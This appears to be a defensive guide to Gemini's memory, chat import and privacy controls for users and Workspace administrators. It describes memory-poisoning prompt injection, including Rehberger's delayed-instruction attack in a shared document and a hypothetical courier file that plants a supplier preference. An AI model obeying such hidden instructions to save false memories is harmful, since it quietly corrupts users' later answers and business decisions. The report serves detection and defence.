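On 26 March 2026, Google released tools for importing a summary or a full chat history from another assistant into Gemini, according to MacRumors' *Google Launches Gemini Import Tool*. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories* reported that Anthropic, Claude's maker, had introduced the same method earlier.

According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, Gemini turns a pasted summary into a new chat and uses it in later conversations. Users can also upload full histories as ZIP files, up to five a day and 5 GB each.

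Google marks each imported chat with a special icon in the list of chats and lets the user delete everything from a particular ZIP file at once. For a pasted summary, Google mentions only the new chat. It doesn't say whether individual details stay labeled with their origin once Gemini starts to use them. A user who later finds a false statement about themselves might not be able to tell whether it came from Gemini or from the old assistant.

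Google's import instructions and the section on imported data in its August 2026 privacy information don't mention any screening for planted memories or malicious instructions. The privacy section says that Google stores imported data with the user's other activity and may use it to train its models. Google's general content classifiers might examine imports, but the company hasn't said that they do.

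This gap matters because people have already tried to plant memories in the assistants that users are likely to leave for Gemini. Microsoft's researchers found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, remember the companies as trusted sources. If an attempt worked, the old assistant could list the company among the user's preferences in its summary. The user would then paste that claim into Gemini, which might treat it as something the user had chosen to share. This would not require an attack on Gemini itself, but it is a possibility rather than a documented case.

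A pasted summary is the safer of the two routes for a user who is willing to read it first. It may be only a page or two long, and the user might notice an unfamiliar company in it. Few people would read through a large ZIP file of old conversations, which could include years of summaries of other people's documents.

Google has treated imported chats as ordinary user data from the beginning. On 28 March, two days after the launch, it updated its privacy notice to cover them explicitly, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies.

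### Defaults in late 2026

Memory depends on Keep Activity, which is on by default for adults signed in to a personal account, according to Engadget. The table shows what these users and people with other kinds of account get by default.

| Account | Memory (past chats) | Connected apps in Personal Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Adult's personal account, United States | On | Off until the user opts in |
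| Adult's personal account, most other countries | On | Off until the user opts in |
| Adult's personal account, Nigeria | Probably on | Not available |
| Adult's personal account, UK | On | Not available |
| Adult's personal account, European Economic Area or Switzerland | On, according to The Decoder | Not available |
| Personal account, under 18 | Not available at the 2025 launch | Not available |
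| Work or school account | Not included in the 2025 launch; administrators have separate controls | Not available |

Google has confirmed the Memory default for Canada and the UK in announcements, and Android Central found it on a US account. For most other countries, the table is based on the assumption that Google kept the same default when it released the feature worldwide. The table lists the availability of Personal Intelligence as Google described it in about September 2026.

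The import rules for Europe are less clear. Google's instructions exclude the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, but its UK announcement offers the import tools to all consumer accounts, and The Decoder describes them as part of the European launch. The instructions are probably out of date. If so, a new user in London can add to Gemini's memory by importing a ZIP file but can't connect a Gmail account to Personal Intelligence.

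## What can a user see, undo or avoid?

A user can change most of these defaults. Google also provides warnings, notices and pages where the user can edit what Gemini has stored. Some of these controls could keep a false entry out of Gemini's memory, while others only help the user find and delete it later.

### Warnings about suspicious content

A user may first learn of an attack from the warning that appears when Google's systems recognise hidden instructions. Google doesn't say whether the warning identifies the malicious email when the user has asked for a summary of several. The user would need to know which email it was to delete it.

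Google also advises users to heed warnings in Gmail, avoid links from untrustworthy sources and be careful with shared content, such as public Gemini chats. This advice is sensible against phishing but would have done little against Rehberger's document, which contained no link.

A simpler precaution, which Google doesn't mention, is to start a new chat after using Gemini to read a stranger's document. The attack described on Embrace The Red needs the user to reply in the same conversation, so starting a new one leaves the delayed instruction behind. With Memory on, Gemini could still refer back to the old chat, but no published attack has carried a delayed instruction into a new chat this way.

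### Temporary chats

Google leaves temporary chats out of the user's chat history, personalisation and model training. It suggests them for private questions, or for ideas outside the user's usual interests that shouldn't influence later answers.

The restrictions cover both reading from memory and writing to it. 9to5Google (2025) lists what Google makes unavailable in a temporary chat:

- personalised responses
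- saving information for future personalisation
- Gems, which are customised versions of Gemini
- connected apps that need the activity setting to be on
- giving feedback on a response

A temporary chat should therefore neither use saved info nor add to it. An Android Authority writer who uses temporary chats also reports that they can't access personal data or earlier discussions. Neither source mentions saved info by name, and nobody appears to have published a test of a memory attack in a temporary chat. If Google's software removes the memory tool from these chats, an attacker can't make Gemini use it, whereas an instruction to the model not to save anything would be easier to get around.

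The user has to choose a temporary chat before opening the document. Gmail and Drive are among the apps that need the activity setting, so someone who wants a summary of an emailed file would have to download it and upload it to Gemini. The University of Michigan's *Delete and start temporary chats in Google Gemini* warns that users can't reopen a temporary chat after leaving it, so someone who later remembers an odd sentence in a summary can't go back and check it.

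Google keeps a copy for longer. Until November 2026 the limit was 72 hours. Google said that Gemini used the last 24 hours of the chat as context for its answers, and that the stored copy helped with system failures and with protecting Google and its users. Human reviewers may read temporary chats to provide that protection. In 2025 Google also said it kept the copy to process feedback, although 9to5Google listed feedback as unavailable.

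Google has announced that it will store chats for about two months, up from three days, when chat history is off. Exame's *Gemini vai guardar conversas temporárias por dois meses* (2026) reports that the change also applies to temporary chats and that no setting shortens the period. According to Dotekománie's *Google si vaše „dočasné“ chaty z Gemini nechá dva měsíce* (2026), a Google spokesperson said that three days was too short to detect, report and investigate complex abuse, and that Google would use the stored chats only for security. OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep the equivalent chats for up to 30 days.

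Google is introducing the change gradually, so some accounts may still have the 72-hour limit in early December. Longer storage shouldn't make memory attacks easier, because Google still excludes these chats from personalisation. But Google will keep a record of each conversation for two months, even though the user can't reopen it.

### Turning off Keep Activity

Turning off Keep Activity has some of the same effects on every future conversation, but it protects less against a false entry in saved info.

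| | Temporary chat | Keep Activity off |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One conversation | All future conversations |
| Chat history | Left out | Left out |
| Model training | Not used | Not used unless the user sends feedback |
| Past chats | Gemini can't use them | Gemini can't use them |
| Saved info | No reading or saving, according to 9to5Google's list | No documented change |
| Gmail, Calendar and Drive | Unavailable | Unavailable |
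| Google's copy | 72 hours, changing to about two months | 72 hours, changing to about two months |

Google requires Keep Activity to be on for Memory and Personal Intelligence. For saved info, Google's instructions require only that the user be a signed-in adult. An attacker might therefore be able to plant a saved-info entry even when Keep Activity is off.

Turning the setting off closes some of the routes that attackers have used. Google lists Workspace, Google Home, Maps, Photos and YouTube among the services that then stop working with Gemini. This would block the kind of calendar attack that Nassi and colleagues demonstrated. Phone, Messages and WhatsApp remain available on Android, so turning the setting off probably wouldn't have stopped Yair's notification attack. The user can also still upload a malicious document.

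If a user with Keep Activity off reports a strange answer, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. It can keep the reviewed material for up to three years and use it to improve its services. On its security help page, Google invites users to report unsafe answers but doesn't mention that reporting one shares their recent chats.

When Google splits Keep Activity into separate settings for history and training, both will be off for people who had Keep Activity off, according to Exame. Google did not say in its announcement which of the two will control access to connected apps.

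### Switching off personalisation

Users with Personal Intelligence can switch it off for a single chat from the Tools menu. Google says Gemini then ignores past chats, saved instructions and data from connected apps. It can still use earlier parts of the same conversation, so switching personalisation off halfway through doesn't remove a false detail that Gemini has already mentioned.

The switch limits what Gemini reads from memory, but Google still saves the conversation, and Gemini can use it to personalise later ones. Google also doesn't say that the switch disables the tool for saving an entry. A temporary chat would better protect someone about to open a stranger's document.

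A related option, "Try without personalization", regenerates an answer without the user's stored information, which could help a user investigate a suspicious answer. If Gemini recommends a dentist in Leeds, but asks where the user lives when it tries again without personalisation, the user has good reason to look for Leeds in Gemini's memory. Gemini's answers vary anyway, so a small difference between two versions proves little.

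Users have to change two settings to switch personalisation off altogether. One controls saved info, and Google says users can stop saving instructions at any time. Doing so should prevent an attack like Rehberger's from saving false facts, but it also prevents Gemini from keeping the user's genuine instructions.

The other setting is Memory. Engadget explains that turning it off stops Gemini from learning new facts but doesn't delete what it has already learned. Turning Memory off has no documented effect on entries in saved info.

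### The notice when Gemini saves an entry

When Gemini calls the memory tool, it displays a notice with a link to the saved info page. In Rehberger's demonstration, a user who spotted the notice could have clicked the link, found the claim that they were 102 years old and deleted it within a minute.

Showing a notice when Gemini saves a memory is reasonable for most entries, because most saves are legitimate and a notice interrupts the user less than a request for approval would. If Gemini has misunderstood a request, the user sees the result immediately and can reverse it.

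The notice is a weak safeguard because it appears after Gemini has saved the entry. Rehberger's victim has just typed "yes" and is waiting to read more about Einstein, so their attention is elsewhere. A user who often asks Gemini to remember things will also have seen many harmless notices.

How much a notice protects the user depends on what Gemini does with the entry. If the entry only makes Gemini suggest ice cream, the user can correct it later. But if Gemini is arranging a delivery, it could give a shop the wrong address before the user looks at the list, and deleting the entry wouldn't bring the parcel back. In such cases, having the user approve the entry before Gemini saves it would be worth the extra click.

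Google doesn't document an approval step for saving an entry in the Gemini app. In its instructions, the user asks Gemini to remember something, and Gemini stores it. Google offers permission choices for actions in browsers and apps ("Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow"), but doesn't say whether these apply to saving an entry.

Even if they did, two of the choices would be risky. A user who chose "Allow for this chat" to save a genuine preference could later upload a malicious document to the same chat. Gemini might then save the attacker's entry without asking again. "Always allow" would extend that risk to every other chat.

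### Finding a false entry

The saved info page is the most reliable place to look, because it lists the actual entries. An attentive user should recognise a false age or city, but a plausible false preference, such as a favourite brand of tyre, is harder to spot months later.

The "Your saved info" label below an answer is another clue, and Google uses the label "Previous chats" for information from earlier conversations. Either label can appear by mistake. Google says "Your saved info" will "usually" appear, so a missing label doesn't rule out a planted entry.

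Eligible users can see what Gemini has learned from their conversations by opening the Memory summary or asking, "What do you know about me?" TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* reports that Gemini had confused some of the reviewer's real interests with experiments carried out in Gemini. The summary exposed this error, but because Gemini can make such mistakes itself, a false detail isn't necessarily a sign of an attack.

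The summary was missing from Gemini's mobile app at launch, according to Infobae's *La nueva función Memory de Gemini permite ver y borrar* (2026). Phone users could still reach it through Gemini's website in a browser. Google's official limits on the feature also mean that many people with Memory on may not have a summary page.

The Memory summary has a history that shows when Gemini added or changed a detail. None of the published descriptions mention a record of the document, email or conversation that prompted the change. A user could look through the chats from that date in Gemini Apps Activity, but this is slow and fails if the user or Google has already deleted the chat.

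It is even harder to trace where an entry in saved info came from. Google's instructions for the page cover editing and deleting entries but don't mention dates or sources. An entry can also remain after the stored conversation that would explain it is gone.

A useful record of a memory entry would show who requested it and what outside material was in the conversation at the time. Kowatek's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory*, a repost of Ars Technica's report, says that Google's developers had trained Gemini not to change its memory without explicit directions from the user, which Rehberger's attack faked. A log that recorded only the request might therefore wrongly attribute the entry to the user.

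### Removing it everywhere

A user who finds the false move to Leeds may have to delete it in several places:

- In saved info, the user deletes the entry itself.
- In the Memory summary, the user can delete the detail or tell Gemini to forget it, but the original conversation remains.
- In recent chats or Gemini Apps Activity, the user deletes every conversation that mentions Leeds.
- In Gmail, the user deletes the removal firm's email or disconnects Workspace from Gemini. Google warns that deleting an email may not affect Gemini's answers until days later.

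Google lets users delete a single chat, the last hour or day of activity, or a period they choose. The last-hour option is useful for someone who notices an attack immediately. Deleting a chat also deletes documents and apps the user created in it, but not a public link to the chat or copies that human reviewers have already examined. Google disconnects those copies from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years.

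A user who deletes the suspicious chat right away may lose the only evidence of how the false entry got into Gemini's memory. It would be better to find the source first, save a copy if it seems worth reporting, and then delete the chat.

Since June 2026, administrators of work accounts have been able to decide whether users can start temporary chats or delete conversations, according to Google's *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations* (2026).

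### How these controls would affect the document attack

Nobody appears to have published a test of Rehberger's attack against all these controls. The table shows how each control should affect his attack, based on its documented behaviour. Unless otherwise noted, it assumes an ordinary text chat with saved info turned on.

| Control | Likely effect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about suspicious content | Prevents it if Google detects the instructions | Gemini can exclude the malicious text |
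| Temporary chat | Should prevent it | The user can't save information for future personalisation |
| New chat after the summary | Should prevent it | The user's "yes" never reaches the conversation that contains the trigger |
| Saved info off | Should prevent it | Gemini stops saving instructions |
| Personal Intelligence off for one chat | Probably does nothing to stop the save | It limits what Gemini reads from memory |
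| Memory off | Probably does nothing to stop the save | Saved info has a separate switch |
| Keep Activity off | Probably does nothing to stop the save | Google doesn't list it as a requirement for saved info |
| Save notice | Only reveals it | The notice appears after the save |
| Saved info page | Reveals it and lets the user undo it | The list contains the false entry |
| "Your saved info" label | May reveal it | The label can be wrong or missing |
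| "Try without personalization" | May reveal it | The user can compare two answers |
| Memory summary | May reveal it | Google doesn't say whether the summary includes saved info |
| Deleting the chat | Does nothing to the saved entry | The entry remains in its own list |

Most of the controls that should prevent the attack require the user to act before anything looks wrong. Only Google's detection of malicious content works without user action.

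### A user who never looks at the screen

Someone who talks to Gemini while driving may miss most of these signs, because the save notice, the link to the list and the labels below an answer are all visual. Google doesn't document a spoken announcement when Gemini saves an entry. SecurityWeek called hands-free use especially worrying in its report on Yair's notification attack.

More people may soon be in this position. Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on Android phones on 4 September 2026, according to Notebookcheck. Some Assistant users have set timers or read messages by voice for years and may never have opened Gemini's settings.

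Google's older instructions exclude Gemini Live from saved info. This is weak reassurance because Yair showed in 2025 that a spoken "yes" could save a false name, and Google has since added other memory features to Live.

A temporary chat is also awkward for this user, because it has to start before Gemini reads the message and can't use many of the apps that make a voice assistant useful. Turning off saved info in advance is more practical, because the driver doesn't have to notice anything during the drive. A driver who wants to keep the feature can check the list of saved info after parking. If Keep Activity is on, the stored conversation may also show a question that Gemini never read aloud.

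## What can a Workspace administrator control?

People who use Gemini on a work or school account share control of it with an administrator, who manages the organisation's Google Workspace accounts through a website called the Admin console. Administrators can decide which company data Gemini reads and how long Google keeps employees' conversations. But Google's documentation doesn't describe a setting that turns off only saved info, or a way for administrators to read or delete an employee's saved entries.

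### Which memory features do work accounts have?

Employees can use Gemini in two places. The Gemini app is the same chat assistant people use at home. The Gemini side panel opens beside an email or file in Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps. Each has its own conversation history, Admin console settings and list of saved instructions.

In 2024 and mid-2025, Google's help pages excluded work and school accounts from saved info in the Gemini app. By August 2026, Google had removed that exclusion from its instructions, which now require only that the user be a signed-in adult. Google probably opened the feature to work accounts in between, but this is an inference from the removal, since Google doesn't appear to have announced the change.

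Google launched the automatic use of past chats in August 2025 for personal accounts only. According to Android Authority, Google also launched Personal Intelligence for personal accounts only, in January 2026. Google's weekly summaries of Workspace changes from 21 August to 27 November 2026, collected in Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes* (2026), include no announcement of either feature for work accounts.

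In May 2026, Google gave the side panel its own memory by letting employees save standing instructions in Docs, such as "Always respond in bullet points" (Google, 2026). Each person can save up to 1,000. In September, Google extended the feature to Gmail, Sheets and Slides, and to Gemini in Drive and Chat (*Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps*, 2026). These apps share one list, so an instruction saved in Gmail also affects answers in Docs.

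According to Google's *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions*, Gemini saves an instruction automatically when an employee uses a phrase such as "From now on". The setting is on by default, and Google doesn't mention asking for approval. Rehberger exploited a similar design in the Gemini app. Nobody appears to have published an attack on Workspace's saved instructions.

Google presents these instructions mainly as a way to set tone and format, but they can also change a document's content. One of Google's examples tells Gemini to include cost estimates in every proposal. A planted instruction could also tell it to include a particular supplier.

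Administrators can't turn this list off. Google tells them that "there is no admin control for this feature". Employees can switch off their own instructions, which stops Gemini from using the list but doesn't delete it.

Saved info in the Gemini app has no documented administrator switch either. Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off* describes settings for access and conversation history but none for saved info or past chats. To rule out saved info, an administrator could turn off the whole Gemini app for everyone or for a particular department or group, but those users would lose the app's other features too.

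### The settings that administrators do have

Most available settings determine what Google keeps, and only a few restrict what Gemini can read and therefore what could end up in its memory.

| Setting | Date | Default | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Workspace apps from the Gemini app | Spring 2025 | On | Limits what can enter memory |
| Conversation history in the Gemini app | May 2025 | On, for 18 months | Determines what Google keeps |
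| Deletion of side-panel history | February 2026 | Kept indefinitely, but employees can delete it | Determines what Google keeps |
| Data sources for Workspace Intelligence | April 2026 | On | Limits what Gemini looks up unprompted |
| Temporary chats in the Gemini app | June 2026 | Allowed | Lets employees keep a chat out of history and memory |
| Deletion of Gemini app chats by employees | June 2026 | Allowed | Determines what Google keeps |
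| Vault retention rules and legal holds for the Gemini app | June 2026 | None until an administrator creates them | Preserves records for an investigation |

### Limiting what Gemini reads

The most useful setting for keeping hostile text away from the Gemini app controls the app's access to Gmail, Calendar, Docs, Drive, Keep and Tasks. In April 2025, Google (2025) told administrators that it would turn this access on by default when the feature left beta, which it did on 13 May.

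When an administrator turns off the Gemini app's access to Workspace data, the app can't look through an employee's email or open their files. According to Google's instructions for the setting, employees also can't upload files to the app from Drive. Someone could presumably still download a malicious document and upload it from their computer. Old chats that used Workspace data remain available, so turning access off doesn't remove any data Gemini has already repeated in them.

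Workspace Intelligence, launched in April 2026, instead gives Gemini more company data to work with. *Introducing Workspace Intelligence* (Kim, 2026) describes it as a system that connects an employee's emails, chats and files in a "knowledge graph", a map of how projects, people and documents relate. Kim, a Google vice-president, adds that it learns the employee's working style and voice from past work and communication. Employees therefore no longer have to tell Gemini which documents a request concerns.

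Workspace Intelligence is on by default on most Workspace plans, according to Thurrott's *Google Workspace Intelligence Now Provides Deeper Context for Gemini Features*. Administrators can switch off Gmail, Chat, Calendar or Drive as a source, but Google recommends leaving them all on.

When an administrator switches off a source, Gemini stops searching it by itself but still reads a file that the employee specifically asks about, according to Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026). Switching off Drive could therefore protect an employee from a malicious file they had never opened, but not if they asked Gemini to summarise the file. Rehberger's attack began with such a request.

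Google also points out that Gemini uses only content the employee already has permission to view. This stops Gemini from revealing one colleague's private files to another, but it does little against a planted document, because the attacker has shared it with the victim.

Workspace Intelligence learns about a person's style, which is arguably another kind of memory. Google's announcements don't describe a page where the employee or the administrator could inspect what it has learned.

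### Deciding what Google keeps

The conversation history setting for the Gemini app took effect in late May 2025. According to Google's *Pre-configure Gemini app conversation history admin settings before they take effect* (2025), the administrator's choice replaced any choice employees had made, and employees can't override it. Administrators can keep chats for 3, 18 or 36 months.

If an administrator turns history off, employees can't return to a chat after leaving it, and Google keeps a copy for up to 72 hours. Google has announced a longer period of about two months for personal accounts, but it isn't clear whether this will also apply to work accounts. Existing chats stay until their normal retention period ends, so turning history off doesn't quickly remove a false statement.

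As on a personal account, turning history off also disconnects the Gemini app from Workspace apps, which limits what can enter memory. It has no documented effect on saved info.

In February 2025, Google (2025) stated that it retained no prompts or responses from Gemini in Workspace apps. A year later, Google (2026) introduced a history that lets employees resume their conversations in the Gemini side panel, and finished releasing it in April. A conversation in Docs doesn't appear in other apps, such as Sheets.

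Google keeps Gemini conversation history indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit. According to Google's *Manage Gemini in Workspace conversation history settings*, administrators can have conversations deleted automatically after 90, 540 or 1,080 days without activity, or let employees choose. They can also stop employees from deleting conversations manually, but neither setting turns the history off.

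Keeping side-panel history indefinitely by default matters more for privacy and investigations than for Gemini's memory. Google says this history lets an employee continue an old conversation, but doesn't say that Gemini uses it to learn about the employee.

### Keeping records in Vault

Google Vault is a tool for preserving and searching an organisation's data, mostly for legal cases and compliance. Administrators have been able to search and export Gemini app conversations with it since February 2025, but at first they couldn't stop those conversations from being deleted. In June 2026, Google (2026) added retention rules, which keep conversations for a set period or indefinitely, and litigation holds, which preserve the data of particular people or departments.

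A retention rule or hold overrides every other setting. If an employee deletes a chat that a rule covers, the chat disappears from their view but stays in Vault, where administrators can still read it. None of this affects what Gemini remembers. Google doesn't say whether Gemini could still draw on a chat hidden from the employee, though this seems unlikely.

According to Google's *Supported services & data types*, Vault covers only the user's prompts and Gemini's responses in the Gemini app. It excludes attached media files and Gems, and the list of supported data doesn't include saved info. An administrator might therefore find the conversation in which Gemini saved a false entry but not the entry itself.

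That page also excludes side-panel conversations, but Releasebot reproduces a Google summary from October 2026 that announces filtered exports for them. The summary doesn't mention retention rules or holds for the side panel. If an employee deletes a side-panel conversation before anyone exports it, the administrator may lose it.

Some organisations don't have Vault. Google's list of plans for the June 2026 update includes Business Plus and the larger Enterprise plans, but not Business Starter or Business Standard. It also includes Vault as a separate add-on.

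### Does any log show a memory write?

Google has given administrators several logs of Gemini's activity, but none has a documented event for saving something to memory. Such an event would let an administrator see when Gemini saved an entry and for whom.

The main log dates from July 2025. Google's *Access Gemini Audit logs using the Reporting API* (2025) describes it as a way to see which Gemini features employees use, in which apps, and for what kind of task. Much of its intended use is ordinary management, such as finding out who needs training.

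The log distinguishes dozens of actions in the side panel, such as proofreading a paragraph or removing an image's background. Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* lists only one value for all actions in the Gemini app. If the app saves a false entry to memory, the log may show only that the employee used the app.

The same list contains an action called "user_confirmed_tools_operation". The name suggests that an employee approved Gemini's use of a tool, but Google does not describe the action. It may have nothing to do with memory.

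Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists the details administrators can search, including the employee's email address, the time, the app and the device. It includes no field for the text of a prompt or a saved entry. Google warns that the list is incomplete and may change, so undocumented fields could exist.

The Gemini audit log goes back up to 180 days. Since August 2025, administrators on some plans have been able to export it to BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, according to Google's *Export Gemini Audit logs to BigQuery* (2025). This could help an organisation keep records for longer, in case a planted preference goes unnoticed for months.

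Other logs show what Gemini read. Since June 2024, the Drive log has recorded an "item content accessed" event for each file Gemini opens to answer a request (Google, 2024). Google later added a similar event for email messages (*Updates to Gmail log events*, 2025). An administrator can use these events to trace a suspicious answer to the material behind it, which an ordinary user can't easily do.

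Google has gone further with audit logging for Gemini Notebook, a separate product for working with a chosen set of sources. Google's *Introducing comprehensive audit logs for Gemini Notebook in the Workspace Admin console* (2026) promises administrators "full visibility" into actions in that product. Google could presumably add a memory event to the main Gemini log.

### A false instruction from a shared file

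Suppose a courier firm shares a price list with an employee in the purchasing department. The file contains a hidden instruction for Gemini to remember that the company always uses this courier. The employee asks the Gemini app for a summary and answers "yes" to a follow-up question, and Gemini saves the instruction. Two months later, a colleague notices that all the employee's delivery plans recommend the same firm.

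This example assumes that an attack like Rehberger's still works and that the employee's account has saved info. Nobody has published such an attack on a work account.

#### What the administrator can find

The administrator first needs the employee's help, because only the employee can open the list of saved info. The employee should take a screenshot of the list before deleting anything. Google doesn't say whether entries show a date, so the administrator has to work out when Gemini saved the entry.

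An administrator can start with the Drive log, which should show which files Gemini read for the employee, and when. The courier's price list will stand out to an administrator who knows what to look for, but an employee who uses Gemini heavily could have hundreds of entries. If the employee downloaded the file and uploaded it to Gemini from their computer, the log probably won't show Gemini opening it.

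The administrator can then search for the conversation in Vault by account, department and date, according to Google's *Use Vault to search Gemini app*. The instructions don't mention searching for a particular word, so the date from the Drive log is useful for narrowing the search.

A Vault export also includes messages from the same conversation up to 12 hours before and after each match. This helps when investigating delayed tool invocation, because the export should contain both Gemini's summary, which includes the suspicious condition, and the employee's later "yes".

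The courier's file is harder to preserve as evidence because Vault can't place a hold on a file that belongs to someone outside the organisation. Administrators can search for the file and export it while employees still have access. The courier could remove the hidden text or stop sharing the file, so the administrator should export a copy promptly.

The administrator can also use the Drive log to see whether Gemini read the same file for other employees. The administrator can't check those employees' saved info directly, but can tell them what to look for.

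#### What the administrator can remove

Google documents no way for an administrator to delete a false entry from an employee's Gemini memory, so the employee has to do it. If 40 employees used Gemini to read the malicious file, the administrator would have to ask all 40 to check their saved memories and trust that they did.

Administrators have more control over the source if it arrived by email. On some of the more expensive plans, they can use Google's security investigation tool to find a malicious message and delete it from employees' mailboxes or quarantine it. This prevents Gemini from reading the message again but doesn't affect a memory entry it has already saved.

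Removing the conversation is awkward. Employees can delete their own chats if the administrator allows it. An administrator could instead shorten the retention period, but the shortest option in the Admin console is three months, and the setting applies to a whole department or group. A Vault rule can remove chats after as little as one day, but it would also remove the harmless chats of everyone it covers.

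#### What the administrator can prevent

Turning off access to Workspace apps would have stopped the Gemini app from reading the price list in Drive. It would also have stopped the employee from using Gemini to find ordinary files and emails, which may be why the company pays for it. A reasonable compromise might be to turn access off only for people who handle payments or often receive documents from strangers.

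Google also runs its own checks for malicious content, which may catch the hidden text without the administrator having to set anything up.

If the employee had used the side panel in Docs instead, any false instruction would have gone into the separate Workspace list, where it could also affect emails and presentations. The setting for Workspace apps wouldn't help because it governs only the Gemini app, and neither would switching off Drive in Workspace Intelligence, because the employee asked about that file. The administrator could only ask employees to turn their instructions off.

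As in the Gemini app, the sources below a side-panel answer can show that Gemini used a saved instruction. Google warns that deleting an instruction is permanent, so here too the employee should save a copy first.

### Temporary chats and the need for records

A temporary chat could have protected the employee in this example, because Gemini shouldn't save anything from it. But it would also have left the administrator with less to investigate. Administrators can turn off temporary chats, and the deletion of ordinary ones, for the whole organisation or for a particular department or group.

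According to Android Authority, employees value being able to ask a sensitive question without leaving a permanent record, but companies may have to keep records by law and regard uncontrolled deletion as a serious liability.

Banning temporary chats would give investigators more material, but it would also take away one of the few precautions employees can use before opening a suspicious file. If administrators blocked deletion, an employee who found a false statement in an old chat would have to leave it there, and Gemini might refer to it again if the account can use past chats.

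For organisations with Vault, the better choice is probably to allow temporary chats and set a retention rule. Google says in its announcement of the temporary chat setting that it always honours Vault rules. This suggests that a temporary chat can stay out of Gemini's memory while Vault keeps a copy for investigators, although Google doesn't explain how the two features work together.

A Vault retention rule has to be in place before the attack. Google's *Retain Gemini app messages with Vault* warns that a new rule can take up to 24 hours to apply, and that Vault won't retain messages employees delete in the meantime. An administrator who creates a rule after hearing about a suspicious file should ask employees not to delete Gemini messages for the next 24 hours.

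Employees should also know about the rule, because their employer could read a temporary chat years later. Someone who starts one to ask about a medical problem may reasonably expect it to disappear.
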